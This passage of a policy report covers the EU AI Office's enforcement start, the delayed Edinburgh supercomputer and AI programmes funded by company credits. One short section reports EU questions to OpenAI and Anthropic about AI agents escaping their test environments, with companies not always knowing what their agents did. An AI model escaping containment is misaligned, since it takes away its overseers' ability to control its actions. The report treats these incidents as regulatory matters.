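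Some senior posts stayed empty for a long time. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce its choice, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, until enforcement began in August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The safety unit also had no head in autumn 2025, but by then it had recruited researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK institute, so the rules have not kept all good candidates away.

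### Missed dates

The parts of the Act that needed work from many different bodies ran late.

| Step | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Early May 2025 | Unfinished in July 2025 |
| National authorities and contact points | 2 August 2025 | 8 of 27 contact points listed by March 2026 |
| Guidance on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Commission missed the date |
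| Rules for high-risk uses of AI | 2 August 2026 | Postponed |
| Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Began on time |
| Rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed |

The Act sets detailed requirements for makers of high-risk systems, which are those it treats as most likely to harm people's safety or rights, such as remote face recognition. The Commission was supposed to publish examples by 2 February 2026 to help companies work out whether their systems were high-risk. A law firm's article on Mondaq (2026) said that without these examples, neither companies nor national authorities could classify systems consistently.

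The technical standards were also late. A standard turns a general requirement, such as "keep adequate records", into steps that an engineer can follow and an inspector can check. The *Joint Letter* from Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, asked the Commission to delay the high-risk rules because most of the standards would not be ready when the rules took effect.

Some of the Act's advisory bodies were also slow to start. In April 2026, civil society groups were still asking the office to set up the Advisory Forum, through which they and companies were meant to advise it (Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*). The Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts can warn the office about dangerous models, first met only shortly before enforcement began.

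### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to deal with these delays. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start once standards or other help for companies were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses (16 months later than planned) and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (a year later). The European Parliament and the member governments adopted an amended version in summer 2026. It gives companies more time to meet the high-risk rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

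The Commission argued, mainly on practical grounds, that enforcing the rules on time would raise companies' costs and slow innovation without a reliable way to tell who was complying. Countries had been slow to appoint authorities and the organisations that check products before sale, and companies had neither standards nor guidance. The Commission estimated that the whole package of changes could save between €297 million and €433 million.

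Critics had begun to organise before the proposal appeared. In the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), the digital rights network EDRi and its allies defended the Act as a safeguard for fundamental and consumer rights, and argued that legal certainty was a reason to leave it unchanged. A delay harms people who lose a job or are wrongly identified because of a faulty AI system, and the Commission's estimate of savings does not include that harm.

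The critics were right to worry about legal certainty. The amending law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the high-risk rules would have started. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* called this the very last minute. Companies that prepared early had spent money to meet a deadline that then moved, and they may well wait longer next time.

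By November 2025 some delay was probably unavoidable, because nobody could certify a product against a standard that did not exist. But the Commission was partly responsible for the lack of guidance it cited as a reason to change the law. According to Mondaq, it then missed the February date largely because it was working on that change.

The original timetable looks unrealistic, since it relied on standards bodies and 27 governments all finishing on time. Politics also played a part, as the Omnibus belonged to a wider campaign to cut regulation. In July 2025, 50 business leaders had asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models (Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025)). The Commission did not grant the pause for those models, and its powers over them began on the original date.

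### The first requests for information

The office used its new powers within weeks, sending information requests to more than 30 companies. Borak (2026) reported this on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An article on Mondaq gives 29 August 2026, which cannot be right because Borak's report came out three days earlier. The error probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which an AFP report mentioned on 1 September (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)).

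The office sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent a second set, on copyright and training data, to about 20 companies, Virkkunen said in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. The safety questions covered how companies monitor their models after release and whether they use outside experts to test them. The office enclosed instructions on how outside testing should work.

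Three weeks is quick for a new regulator. The EU's rules for large online platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal case under them, against X, within months, but imposed no fines in the first year.

The office took longer to deal with the answers. In early November, about 11 weeks after sending the questions, it was still analysing the replies. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which had happened in Europe.

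Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The duty to report is of limited use when a company has not noticed an incident. Article 92 allows the office to look for such problems by testing models itself, but testing takes far more skilled staff than sending out questions. Virkkunen mentioned formal investigations as a possible next step.

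### What a legal mandate protects

The AI Office is much harder to abolish than the institutes in London and Washington, which have no statutory basis. The Commission could rename the office or merge it with another department but would still have to enforce the Act. Ending that duty would take a new law agreed by the European Parliament and the member governments. Even the Omnibus, which mostly postponed and simplified rules, took eight months.

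The high-risk rules stalled despite the mandate. The powers over models started on time because most of the preparation was up to the Commission, which had a year to talk to companies and build a team before enforcement began. A legal deadline puts pressure only on those who would face consequences for missing it. The high-risk rules depended on governments and standards bodies that faced few consequences when they missed a date, and the EU moved the deadline.

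A legal mandate can add to the strain on a small staff, because a body with legal duties is less free to do less when its budget is tight. Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for the AI Office, and the Omnibus added more before the posts to handle them were secure. The office can still choose which companies to examine first. Touzet's advice to concentrate on a few of them is sensible with fewer than 40 people, but the office may then meet its other duties only on paper.

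The Act also does not oblige the Commission to fine a company when doing so is politically risky. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The Commission both decides on AI fines and negotiates trade with the US. It could leave a strong case alone to avoid a dispute, while the office continued to send questions and hold dialogues.

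The think tank Bruegel has examined whether an independent agency should take over the Commission's digital enforcement, including the AI Act, partly because of the risk that enforcement will be too harsh or too lenient. An agency would be further from trade negotiations. But setting one up would require another law and a period of reorganisation, and the agency would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

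## The Edinburgh supercomputer: announced, cancelled and restored

Scientists will use the UK's next national supercomputer, now under construction near Edinburgh, for general research such as predicting extreme weather and designing aircraft engines. Although it is not an AI safety programme, its history matters for such programmes because it is the clearest case of what can happen to money that a government announces but never allocates.

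### From Budget speech to building site

In March 2023 the Conservative chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, announced about £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, a group of computers for AI work. The exascale machine would be able to do a billion billion calculations a second, about 50 times as many as the existing national machine, ARCHER2. That October, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) named the University of Edinburgh as the preferred site for it. UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* described the project as "subject to full business case approval" and gave no separate sum for it. BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* later put the sum at £800 million.

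When UKRI named Edinburgh as the site, the university's supercomputing centre, EPCC, already had a new £31 million wing to house the machine, funded by a regional investment deal, according to EPCC's *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing* (2023). A history of the centre in EPCC (2026) dates its newest computer room, and the large power supply that came with it, to December 2020. Press reports of the cancellation gave the mistaken impression that the university had spent the £31 million because of the government's promise.

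| Date | Event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Hunt announces both computing projects | About £900m for the two |
| October 2023 | UKRI names Edinburgh and plans to install a first part in 2025 | £800m |
| August 2024 | New Labour government cancels the project | £800m withdrawn |
| June 2025 | Labour restores it in the spending review | Up to £750m |
| June 2026 | Builders start extending the computer room | |
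| July 2026 | Competition to supply the hardware opens | |
| Early 2027 | Planned choice of supplier | |
| December 2027 | Planned switch-on | |
| Early 2028 | Planned opening to researchers | |

Builders had completed the steel frame by September 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). The extension will raise the room's power capacity from 6 to 30 megawatts, of which the computer can use 24.

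The £750 million covers building the machine, running it for five years and a contingency. Nobody has published a similar breakdown of the £800 million, so it isn't clear that the new version is cheaper. It may also be slower. EPCC promises at least exascale speed in *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), but the National Audit Office, in *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026), expects the machine to reach that speed only in the best case. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, told a 2025 event that the UK would not have an exascale system, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Event summary*.

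UKRI will not know how fast the supercomputer will be until it has bids from suppliers. Its chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs in June 2026 only that the machine would be among the world's 50 fastest (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Because the budget is fixed at £750 million, higher prices will mean fewer processors, so the project could stay within budget and still deliver much less than ministers hoped for.

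### How much of the delay came from the cancellation?

The 2025 date applied only to installing the first part of the machine, so comparing it with an opening in 2028 would exaggerate the delay. The main hardware cannot be installed until the building is ready, which EPCC expects in autumn 2027, though LBC's *Construction work starts on £750m national supercomputer* says the end of that year. If installation begins in October 2027, it will be 22 months after December 2025, the last month that would have kept the original promise.

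The project remained cancelled for ten months, from August 2024 to June 2025, a little under half of the 22 months. The current plan gives a rough idea of what accounts for the other 12. It allows about 28 months from the June 2025 funding decision to installation, and the table applies the same interval to earlier dates.

| If the money had come in | Installation would begin in | Months after December 2025 |
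|---|---|---|
| October 2023, when UKRI named the site | February 2026 | 2 |
| August 2024, when Labour cancelled the project | December 2026 | 12 |
| June 2025, when it did come | October 2027 | 22 |

On this estimate, the original timetable was about two months too short even with immediate funding. The project then spent ten months without an allocation, mostly under the Conservatives, and another ten cancelled under Labour. The estimate assumes that preparation before August 2024 saved no time after June 2025. If staff did useful work in the first ten months and later had to repeat it, the cancellation could explain as many as 20 of the 22 months of delay. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the earlier planning survived.

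The current dates could slip too. ARCHER2 was never cancelled, but it still opened 18 months late because its new hardware and software needed far more testing than its planners expected.

The delay is longer when measured against what scientists had asked for. The National Audit Office found that UKRI already believed the country needed an exascale machine when ARCHER2 opened in 2021. UKRI and the business department commissioned a business case for one but did not approve it. A government review in 2021 also concluded that one was needed, and another in March 2023 recommended starting work immediately so that the machine would be ready by 2026. Chapman told MPs that UKRI had seen the need in good time but that there "was not enough fiscal headroom". The auditors blamed both UKRI and its parent department, DSIT, for acting too slowly. Both explanations can be right, since DSIT and UKRI had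 no overall computing strategy until July 2025 and so no agreed plan for replacing ARCHER2.

Once ministers acted, the project did not have to wait for a new grid connection, which can take several years to install, because the university had already paid for one. The auditors concluded that the machine could start in 2027 only because of this.

### Was the first promise funded?

Labour and the Conservatives still disagree about whether the Edinburgh supercomputer had any funding when Labour shelved it. At the time, DSIT said that the previous government's spending plans had contained no new funding for the project, according to LBC's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding* (2024). Feryal Clark, a junior minister, repeated this in a written answer that September, published in Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024). She wrote that the 2023 Budget had announced the project, but "no new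 funding was allocated for it".

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, went further in November, telling a Lords committee that he had inherited large programmes without "a single penny allocated to them" (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024)). He said that nobody had been able to show him a DSIT document confirming the supercomputer's funding, and that he had cut nothing because "the programme did not exist in the first place" (Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024)).

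The Conservatives' science spokesman, Andrew Griffith, replied that his party had raised research spending to a record £20 billion a year and that the supercomputer was one of the projects to benefit. He added that officials had expected DSIT to underspend its budget in the election year. In a Commons debate in September 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Dawn Butler and Andrew Griffith* (2024), he said the investment was going through UKRI, which received nearly £9 billion a year and would have received more under the Conservative manifesto. In May 2025 Alan Mak, by then shadow technology secretary, still called the project "fully funded". Kyle answered that the "money never existed", according to PublicTechnology's *Money for new national supercomputer never existed minister says* (2025).

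The two parties were partly talking about different things. Griffith meant that UKRI could have fitted the machine into a budget it had or expected to get, while Kyle meant that nobody had set the money aside. The evidence supports Kyle on that point. The extra money in the Conservative manifesto depended on winning the election, and one year's underspend cannot pay for a machine that takes years to build and run.

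UKRI also had little room in its budget. In November 2023, a month after naming Edinburgh, it began restricting its infrastructure projects because it expected to overspend. Spread evenly over five years, £800 million would have been £160 million a year, more than three times what UKRI spent on digital infrastructure in 2024/25. UKRI could have paid this only by taking money from other research.

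Kyle exaggerated when he said that the programme did not exist, because it had a site, a computer room and a detailed proposal. By his own account, he could have kept it by cutting £800 million from elsewhere in his budget or asking the Treasury for more money. The National Audit Office attributes the cancellation to "short-term affordability challenges", which sounds like a decision about priorities.

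Before June 2025, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, changed the government's borrowing rules in her first Budget to allow more investment in infrastructure. The university's principal had also been lobbying ministers to restore the money, according to Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh’s vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*. The spending review probably mattered most, because it was the first chance to give the machine a multi-year allocation.

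### The computers that kept their money

In the same week of August 2024, Labour withdrew £500 million from the AI Research Resource. *UK Government Scraps £1.3bn Earmarked for AI and Tech Innovation* (Jackson, 2024) describes the resource as two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government kept another £300 million for the programme because DSIT had already distributed the money.

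This is an unusually clear example of how allocating money protects a project. The same ministers were looking for savings in the same department, but they let the computing projects that already had money keep it. Cancelling those projects would have saved little, and the universities could have complained about being left with unfinished machines.

Hunt announced Isambard-AI and the Edinburgh supercomputer in the same Budget, but Isambard-AI was ready far sooner. It entered the world's top ten publicly available supercomputers in June 2025, 27 months after that Budget, according to the UK Government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. Reeves restored the Edinburgh project the same week.

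Edinburgh also had an existing site, with 30 years of experience in running national supercomputers and a better power supply than most universities have, so having a site does not explain the difference. A prefabricated building might have saved some of the roughly 16 months that Edinburgh's extension will take, but the builders did not start until a year after the money arrived, and the machine would still have needed a supplier.

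UKRI could also have saved time by choosing a supplier without a competition, known as a direct award. The Edinburgh competition opened at the end of July 2026 and should produce a winner in early 2027, so skipping it would have saved about six months at most. UKRI would also have been spending hundreds of millions of pounds without comparing rival bids.

The wait for money was much longer than either of these. Edinburgh waited 20 months for an allocation after the site was named, so funding is the most convincing explanation for Bristol's lead. But Isambard-AI's advantage may partly be that it was small enough to fund early. The £300 million covered the whole AI Research Resource, and a department can find £300 million much more easily than £800 million.

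Labour later committed more money to the AI Research Resource than it had cut. In June 2025 it announced an extra £1 billion to expand the country's AI computing twentyfold by 2030. By June 2026 DSIT was planning to buy a system that could use several kinds of chip, so that British chip companies could compete to supply it.

### What the auditors found elsewhere

Funding a project does not guarantee its success. The National Audit Office also examined UKRI's Infrastructure Fund, which pays for large laboratories and equipment but not for the Edinburgh supercomputer. The fund has approved 30 projects at a total cost of £2.04 billion. Of the 24 under way in December 2025, 14 (58%) faced no major threat to their planned results, according to their own teams.

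UKRI set maximum budgets for two projects in 2020, before it was clear what they would involve. It approved their business cases in 2021 and 2022, when the designs were still immature. One project was an upgrade of the John Innes Centre, a plant research institute. UKRI's contribution has since risen from £318 million to £368 million, but the centre will still get less than the business case described.

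The other was an upgrade to a research aircraft that first flew in 1981. Its business case called the project "very low risk" before anyone had done detailed feasibility studies. Designing a new fuel system proved much harder than expected, and the team spent £9.5 million on instruments that it then dropped from the plan. In February 2026, after the project had spent £46 million of its £49 million, UKRI decided to retire the aircraft.

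Chapman defended that decision to MPs, saying that drones and ground instruments had improved since 2021 and that about 80% of the new equipment could still be used elsewhere. Retiring the aircraft may well have been sensible by 2026, but better drones do not excuse the original risk assessment, because the auditors found that the upgrade would have fallen short of its plan even if UKRI had kept the aircraft.

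The auditors thought UKRI had done too little to challenge optimism bias in the research councils, which propose projects and want them funded. Some business cases had little or no contingency and did not explain why the budget would be enough. Chapman said UKRI now has independent advisers check every proposal, requires a contingency, and increasingly pays for detailed planning before it commits to the whole project. Some of that planning money will be spent on projects that never happen, but the sums are small compared with the cost of the aircraft upgrade.

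UKRI also found it hard to move money from slow projects to faster ones. The manager of the Infrastructure Fund can normally do this, but UKRI suspended that power from November 2023 to July 2025 to avoid overspending. Some projects fell behind while others could not speed up, and together they spent £81 million (18%) less than planned over two years. UKRI says each project will still get its full budget, but it has not added the unspent money to the fund's later budgets, so there will be less for new projects.

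In December 2025 UKRI also withdrew from four projects that it had already approved and announced, partly because its new budget was too small. It had wanted to spend about £470 million a year through the fund but allocated an average of £265 million. The four projects had received only small sums for early work, which made them easy to drop.

After negotiating with the Treasury, DSIT can now move 1.5% of its research spending between years. Chapman told MPs that this was about enough and that he would rather have it than a ten-year budget. He reasoned that research rarely goes to plan, and that a strict annual limit encourages people to spend money badly just to meet it.

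The National Quantum Computing Centre has long-term funding and a flexible plan. Officials let some work start before full approval, and planned the first five years in detail but the next stage only in outline. In July 2025 the Treasury approved at least £287 million over ten years. When construction ran late, the centre used laboratory space in a nearby building. Even so, its parent research council froze hiring for a year from September 2024, which made it harder to recruit in a field where companies were already competing for the same people.

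### Thirteen months between machines

ARCHER2 was due to close in November 2026, 13 months before its successor starts. The new machine will not open to researchers until early 2028.

Chapman told MPs there "should be no gap for the users". UKRI is spending £76 million on four smaller systems, in Birmingham, Cambridge, Edinburgh and London, according to ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*. Researchers can also use Mary Coombs, a machine in Cheshire with about the same capacity as ARCHER2, and some of Europe's largest supercomputers. Chapman said that together the British systems would provide more computing than ARCHER2 did.

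Total capacity isn't all that users need, though, because a simulation that needs most of a large machine can't easily run on four small ones. The most demanding jobs had been getting priority on ARCHER2, and no other British system could run them. Mary Coombs also already has its own users.

EPCC's director called the early closure inexplicable in the centre's autumn 2026 newsletter. He saw one benefit in the long wait, which has given scientists time to adapt much of their software to the type of processor the new machine will use. UKRI had already extended ARCHER2's life once, to November 2026. Another extension would have been harder to arrange, because suppliers are often unwilling to support a supercomputer for much more than five years.

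## Programmes that rely on company contributions

The Edinburgh supercomputer had one funder, so ministers could cancel and restore it without asking anyone else. Some newer programmes also depend on AI companies, which mostly contribute computing time or free use of their models. This help can make a programme much bigger than its public budget would allow. But a company can withdraw its help, and some of these companies make the models that governments are trying to test.

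Four programmes in the UK and US have relied on companies' goodwill, though only the Alignment Project is mainly about making AI safe. It is the UK institute's fund for safety research and has 16 backers. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced in October 2026, will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. In the US, the National AI Research Resource gives researchers and students access to computing and data, and the far larger Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up science.

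| Programme | Public money | Outside contribution | Main form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | UK share not published | Part of a £27m total, including £5.6m from OpenAI | Grants, cloud credits and venture capital |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Up to £200m from OpenAI and Anthropic | Computing, model credits and technical help |
| National AI Research Resource | $30m in a 2026 spending bill | Donated computing in the pilot | Computing |
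| Genesis Mission | Over $5bn from about 15 agencies | $2.5bn | Computing, model access and tokens |

### What a credit is worth

A credit entitles a programme to free use of a company's computers or AI models, up to a stated value. That value depends on the price used to calculate it.

For example, a company might give a programme £100 million in model credits, valued at its list price. If large customers usually get a 30% discount, the programme could have bought the same use for £70 million. If each £1 of use at list price costs the company 40p to supply, the gift costs it £40 million. The programme might never have needed more than £25 million of use, in which case the rest only makes the announcement look better. But when computing is scarce, the company loses sales by giving it away, so the gift may cost it nearly as much as paying customers would have spent.

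Credits often expire and normally work only with the company that issued them. Price changes also affect them. Companies charge for their models by the token, a small piece of text. If a company halves its prices, a credit for a fixed sum buys twice as many tokens, but a promise of a fixed number of tokens still provides only that number.

Announcements sometimes add public and outside money together. In February 2025 the British government announced £82.6 million in research funding, of which £37.9 million was its own and £44.7 million was co-investment, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK-backed AI companies to transform British cancer care*. Anyone who saw only the total would have thought the government was spending more than twice as much as it was. techUK's summary of the October 2026 Budget avoided this problem by listing the Biosecurity Lab's £100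 million separately from the companies' credits.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. It offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million and can add computing time. Private investors can also buy shares in companies working on alignment. Amazon's cloud business promised up to £5 million in credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The announcement did not make clear whether the £15 million included the credits. If it did, up to a third of the original fund was credits rather than cash.

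OpenAI, Microsoft and several other backers joined the AI Security Institute's fund for alignment research in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60 projects, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute published the size of OpenAI's contribution but not the British government's, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fund is public money.

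The 60 projects received an average of about £450,000 each. At that rate, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33, and OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12. With 16 backers, the fund could survive the loss of any one company, but it would support fewer projects. A backer that left halfway through a grant would cause more trouble, because the fund normally pays researchers monthly, after they have done the work. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) covers projects that run late or can't be completed, but has no entry on a backer pulling out.

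In February 2026 the UK government said that a second round of the Alignment Project was "due to open this summer" (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). By August the AI Security Institute said on the fund's website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*). It gave no reason, but a lack of applicants can't be the explanation, since the fund had turned away more than 700 in the first round.

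Company money can pay for more grants, but a shortage of staff time may still hold a programme back, because each grant takes up the time of specialists whom the institute finds hard to recruit. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and planned for each team to spend four weeks improving its application with a research sponsor. Sponsors then keep in touch with the successful teams, typically through monthly calls.

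The first timetable also allowed little time. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set aside one week to assess all initial applications and scheduled final decisions for no later than 19 November 2025. The government announced the grants three months after that date, although successful applicants may have heard earlier.

Private funders can also bypass a government fund. Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist when the Alignment Project opened, now leads Resolution, a non-profit that works on alignment. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution raised $160 million (about £120 million) from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in its first couple of months. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's budget. Philanthropic money on this scale makes alignment research less dependent on AI companies, but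 it gives public programmes another rival for the same researchers.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Two companies have promised up to two-thirds of the AI Biosecurity Lab's announced resources. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide "up to £100 million" in credits, model access and technical support, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* left out "up to", so it did not show that Anthropic could contribute any smaller amount.

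The government's text does not give the price used to value the credits, the period they cover or the consequences if a company withdraws them. Google DeepMind has promised to work with the lab on research and "will look to provide" access to its models, which is an even weaker commitment than the credits. Basecamp Research, a British company, will contribute its own biology models and expertise.

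If both large contributions disappeared, the lab would still have its £100 million in public cash, provided the government allocated it. It could spend some of that on access to models, but this would leave less for scientists and equipment. Replacing all the credits at their announced value would cost twice the lab's cash budget. The lab probably wouldn't need to replace them all, but some of the access isn't for sale. Companies limit what their public models will answer about dangerous pathogens, and a biosecurity lab needs to ask such questions.

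OpenAI provides its part of the access through a programme described in its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The company sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, for "trusted developers" working on biological defence. Checking who gets such a model makes sense, but it also means that a public laboratory's research will depend partly on a company's judgement of whom to trust.

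The US government could also interrupt the supply. Another order like the one that barred foreign users from two Anthropic models in June 2026 could leave the lab with credits it could not use, even if Anthropic wanted to keep its promise. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) had already noted questions about digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it relies on) when the two companies joined the project. Those questions are more pressing for the lab, which depends on American companies for its everyday tools.

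### The American programmes

The National AI Research Resource began as a pilot that relied on donated computing. Such a pilot lets a government find out what researchers need before it spends much of its own money. But by the time the pilot ends, researchers may have designed their work around computing that the donors no longer want to provide.

Public money reduces that risk because it lets the resource keep some computing available if a donor leaves. MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that the House of Representatives passed a fiscal 2026 spending bill with $30 million in new money for the resource. But $30 million is small for a service meant for the whole country, and the bill covers only one year.

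A presidential order created the Genesis Mission in late 2025, and the Energy Department leads it. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, model access, tokens and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Around 70 organisations have joined its consortium, up from about 40 in July 2026.

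Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November 2026 would instead allow up to about $468 million for work related to the mission, across three of the department's offices. The companies' pledges are more than five times that figure, but this comparison overstates their relative size because the Senate's money is for one year and the pledges have no stated period. The agencies might also have spent some of their $5 billion on similar research anyway.

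The mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that a lack of funding was limiting what the mission could achieve. The work he described included preparing scientific data for AI and upgrading laboratory instruments. Free tokens may help with the data, but somebody still has to check it, and tokens can't buy a new microscope. The companies' $2.5 billion therefore can't make up for the smaller sum that Congress refused.

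If the companies left, the mission would lose about a third of its announced resources. It could continue, because the Energy Department's laboratories own some of the world's fastest supercomputers and employ thousands of scientists. Its researchers would mainly lose the companies' best models, which the laboratories could not quickly build.

### When one partner waits for another

A company can promise its contribution with or without conditions. It might release credits only after the programme has hired a director, or agree to match whatever the government pays. Governments set conditions too, often because they don't want to be left paying for everything.

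These conditions can stop a programme before any pledge fails. For example, a company might withhold its best models from a partner laboratory until the laboratory has a qualified team and a secure computer system. The finance ministry might refuse to fund either until the company has signed, and good scientists might not apply until they know which models they would be able to use. Each demand is sensible, but together they leave every party waiting for another to act.

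A government can avoid waiting for company contributions by paying for a small version of the programme first. In November 2024 the UK launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research with £8.22 million of public money and invited companies to add more, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead*. The laboratory could begin work without knowing whether companies would contribute.

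A programme that has planned to receive the full amount is in a weaker position. Suppose a government plans a £60 million research programme, funded half by public money and half by company pledges. It needs £20 million for fixed costs, such as secure offices and a core team, and will spend the rest on projects at £500,000 each. Companies then fail to pay a third of what they pledged, or £10 million.

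| Invented example | Public cash | Company money | Left for projects | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pledges arrive | £30m | £30m | £40m | 80 |
| A third fail and the public cash stays | £30m | £20m | £30m | 60 |
| A third fail and the government only matches the companies | £20m | £20m | £20m | 40 |

If companies contribute less but public funding stays the same, the programme loses a sixth of its money but a quarter of its projects, because its fixed costs don't shrink. Under a matching rule, the government also contributes less, and the programme loses half its projects.

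The outcome is worse if the companies give only computing credits. Under the matching rule, fixed costs would then use up all £20 million of the public cash, leaving the programme with £20 million of computing and no money to pay researchers to use it. A planner can check for this by asking whether the guaranteed cash would pay for a useful team if every company left.

### Why governments accept the help

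The contributions are large compared with what governments spend on AI safety. Even at half its stated value, the £200 million for the Biosecurity Lab exceeds the UK institute's original budget of £60 million a year. Company contributions can also arrive quickly. A company can open an account for a laboratory in days, while the competition to supply the Edinburgh supercomputer will take at least five months.

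Access to unreleased models is harder to replace than money. The UK institute could not simply have bought its early access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was not on public sale. Security experts widely cited the institute's findings, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But such access lasts only as long as the company allows. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reports that when the Alignment Project opened, some researchers doubted that voluntary partnerships could keep up with AI while private companies controlled access to the strongest systems.

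Outside funders can also sometimes support longer projects than a government body can. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, but allowed six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The shorter period was probably meant to fit the government's financial year, which ends in March. Some applicants complained that they had no time to recruit anyone for such short projects.

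These contributions cost the companies fairly little. Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Its £100 million for the lab, about $134 million, would be roughly 1% of that even if it were worth the announced value and given in a single year. In return, Anthropic gets goodwill from ministers, scientists who are used to its tools, and perhaps a paying customer when the credits run out. A government can still accept the gift, but it should plan for the later bills.

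### Money from the companies under test

The institute that runs the Alignment Project also tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies support the fund. The British government also signed an agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 on AI security, infrastructure and the use of AI in public services, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

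As with company donations to the proposed NIST Foundation, staff might soften a report to protect a colleague's funding, even if nobody asked them to. The institute's published work shows little sign of this so far. In August 2026 it published alarming test results on Anthropic's Mythos model, although Anthropic was already one of the fund's backers. OpenAI's £5.6 million is also less than a tenth of the institute's taxpayer-funded annual budget, so losing it would not stop the testing.

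Anthropic's support for the fund did not make it a reliable partner. In September 2026 it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and the next month it promised credits to the Biosecurity Lab. Ministers who want to press Anthropic on testing now have to consider whether the lab could lose those credits as a result.

Companies may also influence which research gets done, even if nobody intends it. A laboratory with £200 million in AI credits will probably favour problems that AI models can help with. If testing sewage for viruses were a better way to detect outbreaks, the credits would do little to pay for it. The government's separate £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures reduces this risk because it is cash.

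Some of the Alignment Project's advisers have ties to organisations that fund it or receive its grants. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on the advisory board, is also on OpenAI's board. The government's announcement of OpenAI's contribution listed him only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, though it identified another adviser, Sydney Levine, as a Google DeepMind researcher. One of the first 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the advisory board. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so his position does not show that he influenced the award.

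People also move between government and the companies. When the Biosecurity Lab was announced, Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic, praised it on the company's behalf. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), which mistakenly gives the sums in euros instead of pounds, reports that he was previously the prime minister's AI adviser. Banning all such links would exclude too many experts, but disclosing them is easy, and the government should have mentioned Kolter's OpenAI role in a press release about OpenAI's money.

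### Safeguards

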